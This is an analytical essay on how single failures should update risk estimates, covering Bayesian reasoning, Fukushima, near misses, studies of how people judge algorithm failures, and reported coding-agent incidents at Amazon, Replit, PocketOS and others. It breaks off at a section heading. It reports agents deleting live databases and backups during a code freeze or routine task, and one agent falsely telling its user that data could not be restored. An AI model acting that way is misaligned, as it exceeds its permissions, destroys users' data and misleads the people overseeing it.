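### When one event should change a lot

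A single event should change our beliefs greatly if it shows that the reasoning behind a low estimate was wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk of one in a billion is the risk *if the calculation is sound*. The full probability of an event X, where A means that the argument is sound, is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

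In their example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, the probability that the argument was flawed would rise from 0.1% to 99.9%.

Suppose a firm's engineers calculate that, with their safeguards, an agent has a one in a million chance per year of deleting a live database. The firm allows a 1% chance that the engineers have overlooked something, in which case the risk is 10% a year, so its overall estimate is about 0.1% a year. If an agent deletes a live database in the first year, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the engineers overlooked something. The estimate for the next year should rise a hundredfold, to 10%, unless the firm finds and fixes the flaw.

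An event can refute a hypothesis only if it is much more probable under some credible alternative. An ordinary outage at a firm that expects one a year doesn't meet this condition. Improbability alone isn't enough, because the exact minute of any outage is improbable under every hypothesis.

### How much Fukushima should have changed estimates

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant to melt down. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) estimated the rate of core melts with and without this accident, counting the three meltdowns as one event. Their data included nine earlier events, the last in 1989, and about 14,500 reactor-years of operation. The table converts their estimates into reactor-years per core melt.

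| Model | Before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Change in estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 per 1,600 | 1 per 1,500 | up 8% |
| Gamma-Poisson | 1 per 2,500 | 1 per 2,300 | up 8% |
| Rate with a steady trend | 1 per 103,000 | 1 per 31,000 | 3.3 times as high |
| Recent years weighted more | 1 per 23,000 | 1 per 500 | 44 times as high |

Under the constant-rate model, Fukushima changes the estimated rate of core melts only a little, because it adds one event to the previous nine while another year of operation adds about 3% to the total reactor-years. Counting the three reactors separately would have raised the estimate by about 30%, but they count as one event because a single tsunami disabled them all. The gamma-Poisson prior of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years lowers the estimated rate but hardly affects how much Fukushima changes it.

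Both models treat a 1960s reactor as equivalent to a modern one. The trend model instead allows for improving safety, so a late accident matters more because it makes the improvement look slower.

The last model reduces the weight of past data by about 19% a year. By 2011, an accident from 1989 had about 1% of its original weight, so the estimate had fallen very low and a single accident could multiply it many times over. The increase is tenfold in the paper's abstract but 44-fold according to its own estimates. The new rate would mean a core melt about every 14 months among the world's 433 reactors, which is hard to believe after more than two decades without one. The published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), concludes more cautiously that the increase was greater than under the classic Poisson models.

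The details of the Fukushima accident are more informative than the number of accidents. Lévêque reports that a Japanese institute had put the yearly chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at the site at less than 1 in 50,000. Historical research has found six large earthquakes on that coast since 869, probably all above magnitude 8, or about one every 200 years. The plant's designers had planned for a wave of about three metres, but the one that struck was more than ten metres high. The accident showed that specific assumptions were wrong, so other plants with similar assumptions needed checking whatever the worldwide average accident rate was. Much of this evidence existed before 2011, so experts could have revised their estimates before the accident.

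Bizet and Lévêque (2016) point out in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* that engineers' safety assessments assume operators comply perfectly with safety standards, and that Fukushima showed they don't. A firm could be making the same mistake if it estimates the risk of its agents by assuming that every engineer reads what they approve.

### Near misses as data

Serious failures are so rare that even a long record may contain little information. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a road crash in a single time step between one in a billion and one in a million. At such low probabilities, the precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of crashes, so records of crash-free driving add little unless they include near misses.

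In *precursor analysis*, nuclear engineers enter the failures from a near miss into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too (*Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, 2021). *The fair reward problem* (2019) uses this conditional probability to measure how close a near miss came to becoming an accident.

A firm could do the same with its agents. Suppose that in six months a permission check blocks 12 attempts to delete live data, each of which had a 5% chance of getting through, and reviewers catch 40 faulty changes that each had a 1% chance. The expected number of outages from these near misses is

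12 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.01 = 1

The near misses imply about two such outages a year, even if none has happened yet. If the near misses occur independently, this estimate has a statistical uncertainty of about 18%, compared with 100% for a count of outages when one is expected. But the firm has to know the 5% and 1% figures to make the estimate. If blocked deletions really had a 15% chance of getting through, the expected number of outages would be 2.2.

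Comparing agents with engineers is harder because logs may capture every command an agent attempts, while an engineer who nearly deletes a database may tell no one. People also tend to misread near misses, often as a sign of safety.

### When reports are selective

A likelihood must account for how we came to see the evidence as well as what happened. Suppose 1,000 firms adopt agents, each with a base rate of one severe outage a year, and a journalist looks for a firm that had at least four in the first six months. If agents have no effect, the journalist will still find one 83% of the time. If agents triple the rate at every firm, the journalist will almost certainly find one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the story should raise a 10% prior only to 12%. A reader who ignores the other 999 firms would use a ratio of 30 and raise it to 77%.

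The journalist's search matters because the hypothesis is about agents in general. If we already knew that agents triple the outage rate at 10% of firms and have no effect at the rest, the probability that they tripled it at a firm with exactly four outages would be 77%, however the journalist found the firm.

Changes in reporting can be just as misleading. If the invented firm became three times as likely to record an outage once it had agents, we should expect 1.5 recorded outages with no change in risk. The likelihood ratio for a tripling of risk then falls to 4, as it did when the volume of changes tripled. Drug regulators recognise this problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. It recommends applying the rule of three to the patients in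 clinical trials instead, even though this can make side effects that never appeared in the trials look more common than they are.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, sensibly suggest starting with an industry's base rates and updating them with a company's own incidents. But their main example infers a failure rate from a single incident, chosen because it was a disaster. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software deployment. Srivastava and Sah treat this loss as the average loss to expect from a deployment, and infer that each deployment had a 98% chance of failure. At that rate, a company would have only a 1 in 2,500 chance of completing two deployments without a failure.

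### Can analysts choose the answer by choosing the prior?

The main objection to Bayesian methods is that an analyst who wants to blame or clear the agents can choose a prior that gives that result. For the same four outages, the vague prior above gives an estimate of 2.4 a year and the firm prior gives 1.17. No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. Lévêque accuses both sides of the nuclear debate of going to extremes, with opponents counting only accidents and some supporters trusting only the models.

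The usual reply is *sensitivity analysis*, which means repeating the calculation with different priors and assumptions and publishing all the results. The table shows the results for the hypothesis that the invented firm's risk tripled.

| Assumptions | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 1% prior | From a 10% prior | From a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per month, base rate known | 30 | 23% | 77% | 97% |
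| Risk per month, base rate uncertain | 14 | 12% | 61% | 93% |
| Risk per change, base rate known | 4 | 4% | 31% | 80% |

Readers can find their own prior in the table or work backwards from their conclusion. If the base rate is known, anyone who still thinks a tripling of the monthly risk is less likely than not must have given it less than about a 3% chance beforehand, and can be asked to defend that figure. For a tripling of the risk per change, anyone with a prior below 20% would still be doubtful, so the disagreement is much easier to understand.

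The choice between classical and Bayesian methods sometimes hardly matters. *Application of the Cox Regression Model for Analysis of Railway Safety Performance* (2020) compared railway safety in 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 for Greece, Estonia and the European Union, and its classical and Bayesian estimates agreed on whether safety had improved or worsened. With only a handful of incidents, the conclusion will often depend on which method is used, and readers need to know when it does.

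A decision may be less sensitive to the choice of prior than the probability is. Bizet and Lévêque calculated the expected cost of nuclear accidents with two priors for a new reactor, one a thousand times higher than the other. Even with the higher prior, accidents added only about €1.70 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, which was small compared with the cost of building the reactor. Suppose a second approval for agents' changes costs the invented firm $100,000 a year and would save it $1 million a year if the risk has tripled. The approval is worth paying for if the probability of a tripling is above 10%, as it is in all but one cell of the table.

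## Experiments on how people judge risk from single failures

After an outage, most managers judge risk by intuition rather than by calculating a likelihood ratio. Psychologists have run many experiments on such judgements. Some suggest that people *over-read* failures, treating them as stronger evidence of raised risk than they are, while others suggest that people *under-read* them. Most of these experiments use simple statistical models, short news stories or gambles, and few involve AI agents.

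Psychologists often report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. With a *d* of 0.35, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 78% for a *d* of 1.1.

### Losing confidence in an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave 361 people data from real applications to business school and asked them to predict how well each student had done. A statistical model used the same data and was more accurate on average. Before the main task, participants saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, 15 of their own, both, or neither, depending on their group. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

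Participants who had seen forecasts from both the model and a person were less likely to choose the model than those who had not seen it perform, even if the model had been more accurate. Across four experiments, seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in it by roughly 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing a person's forecasts clearly lowered confidence in the person in only one of the four.

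The effect was weaker in a second task, ranking US states by their number of air passengers. Among 410 participants, those who had seen the model beat them were not significantly less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues had already found some weaker results in similar studies, so they repeated the experiment with 1,036 people. This time the difference was significant but modest. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

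Losing confidence in the model may have been reasonable. In the larger experiment, participants estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

| Forecaster | Estimate after seeing no forecasts | After seeing only their own | After seeing only the model's | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 2.2 |

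Participants halved their estimate for the model after seeing its forecasts, and halved their estimate for themselves after seeing their own. Both new estimates were closer to the truth. Participants' mistake was to reject the model in favour of a forecaster who was even worse. A firm would make the same mistake if it took a task away from an agent after one outage without checking how often its engineers cause outages on that task.

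Other research is mixed. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) notes that early tests did not always support the belief that people distrust algorithms. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews earlier work and reports that an algorithm's errors put people off more than a human adviser's do, but not if the algorithm can learn. It also cites evidence that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. People may therefore lose trust in an AI system after a failure but blame it less than they would blame a person.

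### From one AI system to another

Longoni and colleagues tested whether people who learn of one system's failure expect other systems to fail too. In their first experiment, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had fallen from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such mistakes in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36).

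Participants seem to have assumed that algorithms are much alike. In a later experiment, the gap shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19 when participants read that the states' algorithms had very little in common. This is weak evidence that this assumption caused the gap, since the text nearly stated the expected answer. The gap also disappeared when a person made the final decision, although the story contained no evidence that this person would catch the algorithm's mistakes.

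Every participant in these experiments read about a failure, so the results cannot show how much the story changed anyone's mind. Participants may have trusted algorithms less from the start. Longoni and colleagues tried to address this in one experiment by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong. The gap remained (d = 0.55), but participants could still have believed that algorithms made errors more often than that average and people less often.

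It can also be correct to generalise more from an AI failure than from a human one. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to be similar because different agencies and contractors build them. But unlike engineers at different firms, two firms' coding agents may run on the same underlying model, in which case a failure at one firm is evidence about the other.

People may also generalise too far from one task to another. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks as humans. They therefore infer too much from its failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users reacted strongly to answers that were less like a human's, even though these were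 no less informative. If an agent deletes a database by making a mistake that a trainee would avoid, people may wrongly conclude that it is even worse at difficult work.

### Near misses that feel like successes

When a permission check stops an agent from deleting a live database, staff could conclude either that the agent is dangerous or that the safeguards work. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations tend to count such near misses as successes. In one study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, though only luck had kept the near miss from being a failure. In another, all participants received data on the chance of failure, and the group that also read about earlier near misses made riskier choices.

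The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risk if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, but more care if they see it as one that almost did. The first interpretation is tempting when a check has blocked every deletion a firm's agents attempted. But a check that lets through 5% of attempted deletions would still stop 12 in a row 54% of the time, so 12 blocked deletions are little evidence that the check is more reliable than that.

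### Learning the odds from experience

An agent's work usually produces neither a failure nor a near miss. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied how people learn about rare events by watching outcomes. They gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two options with small cash payoffs. Half read the exact odds. The others pressed a button for each option as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome per press, before choosing which option to play for money.

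In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were when they had read the odds, and less likely when they had learned from experience.

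Small samples explain much of this. Students typically pressed the buttons 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. An outcome with a 10% chance on each press has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses. In the problem above, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its probability implied gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Researchers have disagreed about whether small samples fully explain the effect. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes the argument that people see rare events too seldom, rather than giving too little weight to those they see. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based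 on description and choices based on experience, but a gap remained even when the samples were nearly perfect. Its size also depended on the type of problem.

Even a thousand observations can be a small sample if failures are rare enough. Suppose one agent change in 2,000 causes an outage and each engineer on a large team watches 1,000 changes. About 61% of the engineers will see no outage. The other 39% will see at least one, which suggests a rate at least twice the true one. If they all relied on their own experience, most would underestimate the risk and the rest would greatly overestimate it. Pooling their records would correct both errors.

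### Judging a decision by its result

After a failure, people also judge whether the decision to use the AI was reasonable. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five studies of undergraduates, using medical decisions and gambles. The first study had only 20 participants, and each rated the same decisions with both good and bad outcomes, so they could notice the comparison.

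*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of that earlier study with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. In the scenario, a man with a heart condition has an operation that should relieve his pain and extend his life but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed. The outcome affected ratings more when the physician had made the decision (d = 1.10) than when the patient had (d = 0.77).

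Most participants said that the outcome *should* count. Among the 44 who said it should not, the effect was still 0.64, though with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

The outcome should not have mattered here because everyone knew that the risk was 8%. With AI agents, the risk is usually unknown, so the outcome is some evidence of how high it was. Suppose a manager gives an agent broad permissions, and we think it equally likely that this creates a 1% or a 10% yearly chance of a serious deletion. If a deletion happens in the first year, the probability that the risk was 10% rises from 50% to 91%. If nothing happens, it falls only to 48%. It is reasonable to think worse of the permissions after a failure, but the manager may still have made a sensible choice given what anyone knew at the time.

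*Hindsight bias* makes an outcome seem more predictable once it has happened (Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, 2019, *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*). Outcome bias instead affects judgments of the decision's quality. The two biases can reinforce each other, because a failure that looks predictable makes the person who allowed it look careless. The senior Amazon employee who called the company's outages "entirely foreseeable" may have been right, but a warning written before the outages would be much better evidence.

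### Do professionals make the same mistakes?

Technical knowledge may not reduce the effect much. Longoni and colleagues repeated their experiment with 202 people who worked or had trained in technology, and the effect was almost the same size as in a representative sample of Americans (d = 0.34 and 0.35). In another experiment, people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge were no less prone to the effect.

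The evidence on professional experience is less clear. Liaw and colleagues asked 181 doctors and medical students to rate bets, such as giving up a certain $10 for a coin flip that pays $20 or nothing. Participants rated bets that won higher than bets that lost, with an effect size (d) of about 0.55. Senior doctors showed less of this bias than students, but older participants showed more once the analysis accounted for seniority. Half of the participants showed no bias or the opposite bias, so a particular expert can't be assumed to be biased.

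These tasks also leave out much of what engineers and officials do. Participants in Longoni's first three experiments earned 35 cents for reading a short story and giving their opinion. Engineers can check logs and argue with colleagues, and they face worse consequences for mistakes. Officials' situation is more like the participants', since they often learn about a failure from someone else's summary, but they can demand more records.

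Dietvorst's experiments also involved a different kind of failure. The forecasting models were slightly wrong nearly every time, so participants saw errors at once, whereas an engineer might work with an agent for months before it causes an outage. Algorithm aversion may therefore describe how people react to a chatbot that often gives wrong answers better than how they react to an agent that rarely breaks anything.

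### A hypothesis about staff and readers

These findings suggest that staff who see thousands of uneventful agent runs will give a failure too little weight, while people who read one vivid report will give it too much. Hertwig and colleagues describe a similar difference over vaccines. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, whereas few doctors have ever seen a case. The researchers offer this as a possible reason for disagreements between doctors and parents, but did not test it.

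The hypothesis goes beyond the experiments in two ways. First, students who read a description knew the exact odds, but a news story about an outage seldom includes how many runs went well. Second, the same engineers might ignore a risk for months and then exaggerate it in the week after an outage. In Hertwig's experiment, the later half of the outcomes students saw predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. However, Wulff and colleagues found that this effect of recent events depended on participants being able to choose when to stop sampling, which staff often cannot do.

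A direct test would randomly assign engineers to different ways of learning about the same agent. One group would see summaries of 2,000 successful runs and then a failure. A second would read only a vivid report of that failure, a third would read the same report with the number of successful runs, and a fourth would read a dry report without the number. Everyone would estimate the agent's failure rate, with a range, before and after learning of the failure. The researchers would then compare each person's change with the change Bayes' rule implies, given their starting range and the information they received. The researchers would also have to tell readers how they chose the run to report.

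If the hypothesis is right, the first group will raise its estimates too little and the second too much. If the third group makes accurate estimates, the main problem is not knowing the number of successful runs, which journalists could fix by reporting it. If the fourth group overreacts less than the second, vividness matters as well. The researchers would need about 120 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups as large as the one in Longoni's first experiment.

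A test inside companies would be more realistic but harder to interpret. Researchers could ask staff each month to predict the number of outages, then compare the predictions with the actual number. But staff may want to defend the agents because they chose them, or blame them because they fear for their jobs, so any difference between their predictions and those of outside readers might have little to do with how each group learned about the failures.

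## How companies and journalists read early agent incidents

Outside the laboratory, people judge AI failures from press statements and news reports, whose writers often have something at stake. One well-documented dispute followed a bad week for Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, three months after the Kiro outage at its cloud business.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's site had four high-severity incidents in a single week, a count it credits to the Financial Times. Details of two outages that week are public. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, the site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed the longer outage to "a software code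 deployment".

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was an obvious possible cause of the outage, because drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But a spokesperson said on 5 March that AWS was functioning normally (Transport Topics' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers*).

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, told staff that its availability "has not been good recently". He asked them to attend the 10 March session of a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional. The Financial Times obtained the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning the failures spread widely. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. It did not specify which incidents the meeting would discuss.

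In a reply published on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools "in any way". In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but did not say which.

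### Can the note and the reply both be right?

The briefing note and Amazon's reply cover different periods. According to Roytburg, the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while the reply describes outages "over the course of a week". Amazon could be right about that week even if AI-assisted changes had contributed to many incidents in the months before.

Companies and journalists also use different categories for AI involvement. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then writes the code by hand has arguably made an AI-assisted change, but not one with AI-written code. An early version of the Financial Times article linked some outages to AI coding tools without claiming that AI-written code had caused them. Amazon's denial that AI-written code was involved therefore doesn't address much of what that version reported.

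Amazon's statement that "the cause was unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its account of the single AI incident. In that account, the wiki was out of date, the tool drew bad advice from it, the engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread. If the engineer would have done the right thing without the advice, the tool was a but-for cause of the incident, as were the other three factors.

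Amazon could reply that the engineer would otherwise have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake. If so, this was preemption, as with the clean-up script. The tool still caused this outage, but using it did not make the outage more likely. However, an engineer who opened the page might have noticed how old it was. Amazon hasn't published enough to show which would have happened.

#### The deleted reference to AI

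Someone removed the reference to AI from the briefing note before the meeting. The best available source for this is Roytburg's report that the Financial Times had seen both versions. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), published in the same magazine six days later, credits the news of the removal to CNBC. Amazon's published reply doesn't mention the removal.

The deletion could mean that managers wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or that someone checked the claim and found it wrong. We would need the list of incidents behind the original wording, and the role AI played in each, to tell which. The first version shows that someone preparing the meeting thought AI belonged on the list of factors. This is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but it doesn't measure AI's effect.

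#### The new safeguards

The Financial Times reported that, according to the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Ars Technica put this in its headline, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

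Amazon seems to have tightened its controls. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, internal documents describe a 90-day reset covering about 335 critical retail systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated checks. If the reset applies to every important change, whether or not the engineer used AI, it is compatible with Amazon's denial of a rule specifically for AI.

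A general reset is weaker evidence of what managers thought of AI than a rule for AI-assisted changes would be. It also makes the following months harder to interpret. If outages became rarer, reviewers may have caught more human mistakes, engineers may have shipped fewer changes, or an unusually bad week may have ended.

#### The lost orders

Many retellings include the figures of 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders on 2 March, and 6.3 million lost orders on 5 March. These figures come from a Business Insider report on internal Amazon documents. Amazon neither confirmed nor disputed them in its published reply.

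The figures measure how much harm the outages did, not how often outages happen or why. About 98% of the reported losses came from the outage on 5 March, so it matters a great deal whether that was the incident involving an AI tool, which Amazon did not specify in its reply. Estimating lost orders also requires comparing total orders with what they would have been without the outage, since some customers who could not check out on Thursday will have placed the same order on Friday.

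### Was it an unusual week?

None of the coverage reported how many high-severity incidents Amazon's shopping site has in a normal week. The table shows how much the inference depends on that number, assuming incidents follow a Poisson distribution.

| Usual rate | Chance of four or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| One a week | 1.9% | 63% |
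| Two a week | 14% | Almost 100% |

If Amazon normally has one such incident a month, something had almost certainly changed, but if it has one a week, a week like this should occur in most years. Quinn, a persistent critic of Amazon's statements, doubted that the outages were unusually frequent or severe, saying "every large company has bad weeks", but he gave no figures either.

Treadwell's email is better evidence. He had access to the records and was writing to colleagues who could check them, so the site's availability had probably got worse. But he could know that without knowing the cause. Some engineers blamed job cuts, which are a possible confounder because Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, in the same months as the supposed trend.

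### How the story changed as it spread

The Financial Times article said that AI was one factor among several and that the note did not identify the incidents. Later versions of the story often dropped one or both caveats. The cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik posted that Amazon was holding a meeting "about AI breaking its systems", and Elon Musk replied, "Proceed with caution."

Harvey (2026) blamed AI-written code in the headline *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*, a day after Amazon denied that any was involved. Tom's Hardware was more careful. Its article *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* noted that Amazon had not confirmed the cause of all its problems, but still judged that the details "seemingly point to the use of AI".

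Some errors persisted after Amazon's denials. The OECD monitor's entry lists AWS among the services that failed, although Amazon said AWS was not involved. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* quotes Amazon's explanation about the outdated wiki, but also reports as fact that Amazon introduced senior reviews for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon had denied in the same reply. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) says Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours" in the earlier incident, but the outage affected only Cost Explorer.

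Much of this coverage is based on one briefing note. Someone who has read five articles about the note still has only one piece of evidence, though they may feel that the evidence is growing.

### What each side stood to gain

Amazon had reasons to play down AI's role. It sells AI coding tools, planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI, and had told staff that AI would let it operate with fewer people. Quinn could not recall AWS ever demanding a newspaper correction over a routine disruption, yet Amazon published two such posts within three weeks when reporters mentioned AI. This suggests Amazon is sensitive about the subject, but not that its account is false.

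Others also had an interest in how the incidents were explained. Employees who fear for their jobs may prefer to blame the tools that could replace them. A story about AI breaking Amazon attracts more readers than one about an outdated wiki. Quinn makes a living advising companies on their AWS bills. Nolan's article quotes an executive at CodeRabbit, which sells code review, on the dangers of code that nobody has reviewed properly.

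A company's motives affect how much weight its statements deserve. If Amazon would have denied AI's involvement whether or not AI was to blame, the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and we should mostly ignore it. Details that hurt the company deserve more weight. Amazon had little reason to invent an engineer who followed bad advice from an AI tool, so that part of its reply is probably true.

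### Four deletions

The Amazon dispute concerned several outages and a possible trend. Most early stories about agents concern a single dramatic deletion.

#### Replit, July 2025

The software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Lemkin blamed the agent and Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised instead of calling it user error, and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

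The main correction was that the data could be restored, which Lemkin discovered after the agent had told him it could not. Investigators should therefore check an agent's account of its own failure against other records.

#### DataTalks.Club, reported in March 2026

Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website when it began destroying the live systems of DataTalks.Club, including a database with years of course data. According to Nolan, a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mix up real systems with ones that were safe to delete. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from AWS.

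Nolan blames the agent in the headline, while Grigorev mostly blames himself. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes. Both accounts can be true. If Grigorev had run the same automation himself, he might have noticed what it was about to delete, or he might have approved the deletion just as quickly.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

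An agent running in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The machine-written entry attributes the deletion to an "autonomous decision" by the agent, which had misinterpreted a routine task. It includes no correction or competing account.

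It also omits how a single agent got enough access to delete both the data and the backups. If PocketOS had kept a copy the agent couldn't access, the same decision would probably have done much less harm.

#### *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026

The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the final cut of an entire season of a reality show, weeks before its premiere. Its sources said this happened after the production company, Mastiff, let the agent onto a server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and delayed the premiere until the next year, but at first said it had not heard whether an agent was responsible.

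TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later attributed the deletion to the "human factor" and "not AI". She said that no agent had acted independently and that the big problem was a failed backup. Landymore (2026) points out in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that her statement does not rule out AI involvement; for example, a person might have told an agent to delete the wrong folder. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff has to re-edit the season but not refilm it.

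#### Can we infer a rate from these cases?

Together, the four stories cover about 15 months, but nobody knows how often agents had the access to delete something important in that time. Four deletions would be one per 2,500 if agents had that access 10,000 times, and one per 25 million if they had it 100 million times. Unreported deletions would raise either rate. Comparing agents with people would also require counting the databases that engineers deleted by mistake, and those deletions seldom make the news.

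News stories also overrepresent failed backups, because a deletion that someone reverses in ten minutes is unlikely to reach a newspaper. Suppose agents cause 1,000 deletions a year and backups fail in ten of them. If reporters hear only about those ten, every story will involve a failed backup, even though backups worked 99% of the time.

The cases are still useful warnings. A company that reads about PocketOS can check whether its own agents are able to delete its backups.

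### Recurring errors

#### "User error, not AI"

Amazon blamed human error rather than the AI in both of its disputes with the Financial Times, and Lindqvist used a version of this defence in Sweden. The defence is wrong to treat these as alternatives when the incident needed both to happen. Even when a person made the mistake, the deployment may still have raised risk, because a new tool can lead people to make more mistakes.

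Suppose a firm's engineers cause one outage a month by following old wiki pages. After the firm introduces an AI assistant, they cause two a month by following its advice instead. Investigators could reasonably label all of these outages user error, even though introducing the assistant doubled the monthly number.

#### Treating the presence of AI as proof that it was the cause

A phrase like "AI-related outages" can cover an agent that deleted a database, an assistant that gave bad advice, and a harmless tool that happened to be in use. As with the Kiro outage, we can learn little from the label unless we also know AI's share of the work.

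Amazon's count of one incident is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the company reviewed the four incidents in the press reports. If AI tools were involved in 80% of changes and made no difference to risk, we would expect about three of the four incidents to involve them, with only a 2.7% chance of one or none. In that case, Amazon's count would be mildly encouraging about AI. If AI tools were involved in only 5% of changes, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of the four incidents involved them even if they made no difference to risk, so we would learn almost nothing from the count.

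#### Treating one case as a trend

The Wharton commentary calls Amazon's experience "a preview of risks every organization faces". Its advice, which includes senior review of critical changes and rehearsing failures in advance, may well be sound, but a week of incidents at one company cannot establish how large the risk is at companies with different tools and checks.

Nolan writes that errors from AI-assisted development "are starting to pile up", but the total number of past errors would grow even if the error rate were constant or falling. Nolan also cites a comparison by CodeRabbit, which examined 470 sets of proposed code changes in public projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. This is a better kind of evidence than a list of disasters, though it counts issues found in review rather than outages, and CodeRabbit sells a product that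 finds such issues.

#### Treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety

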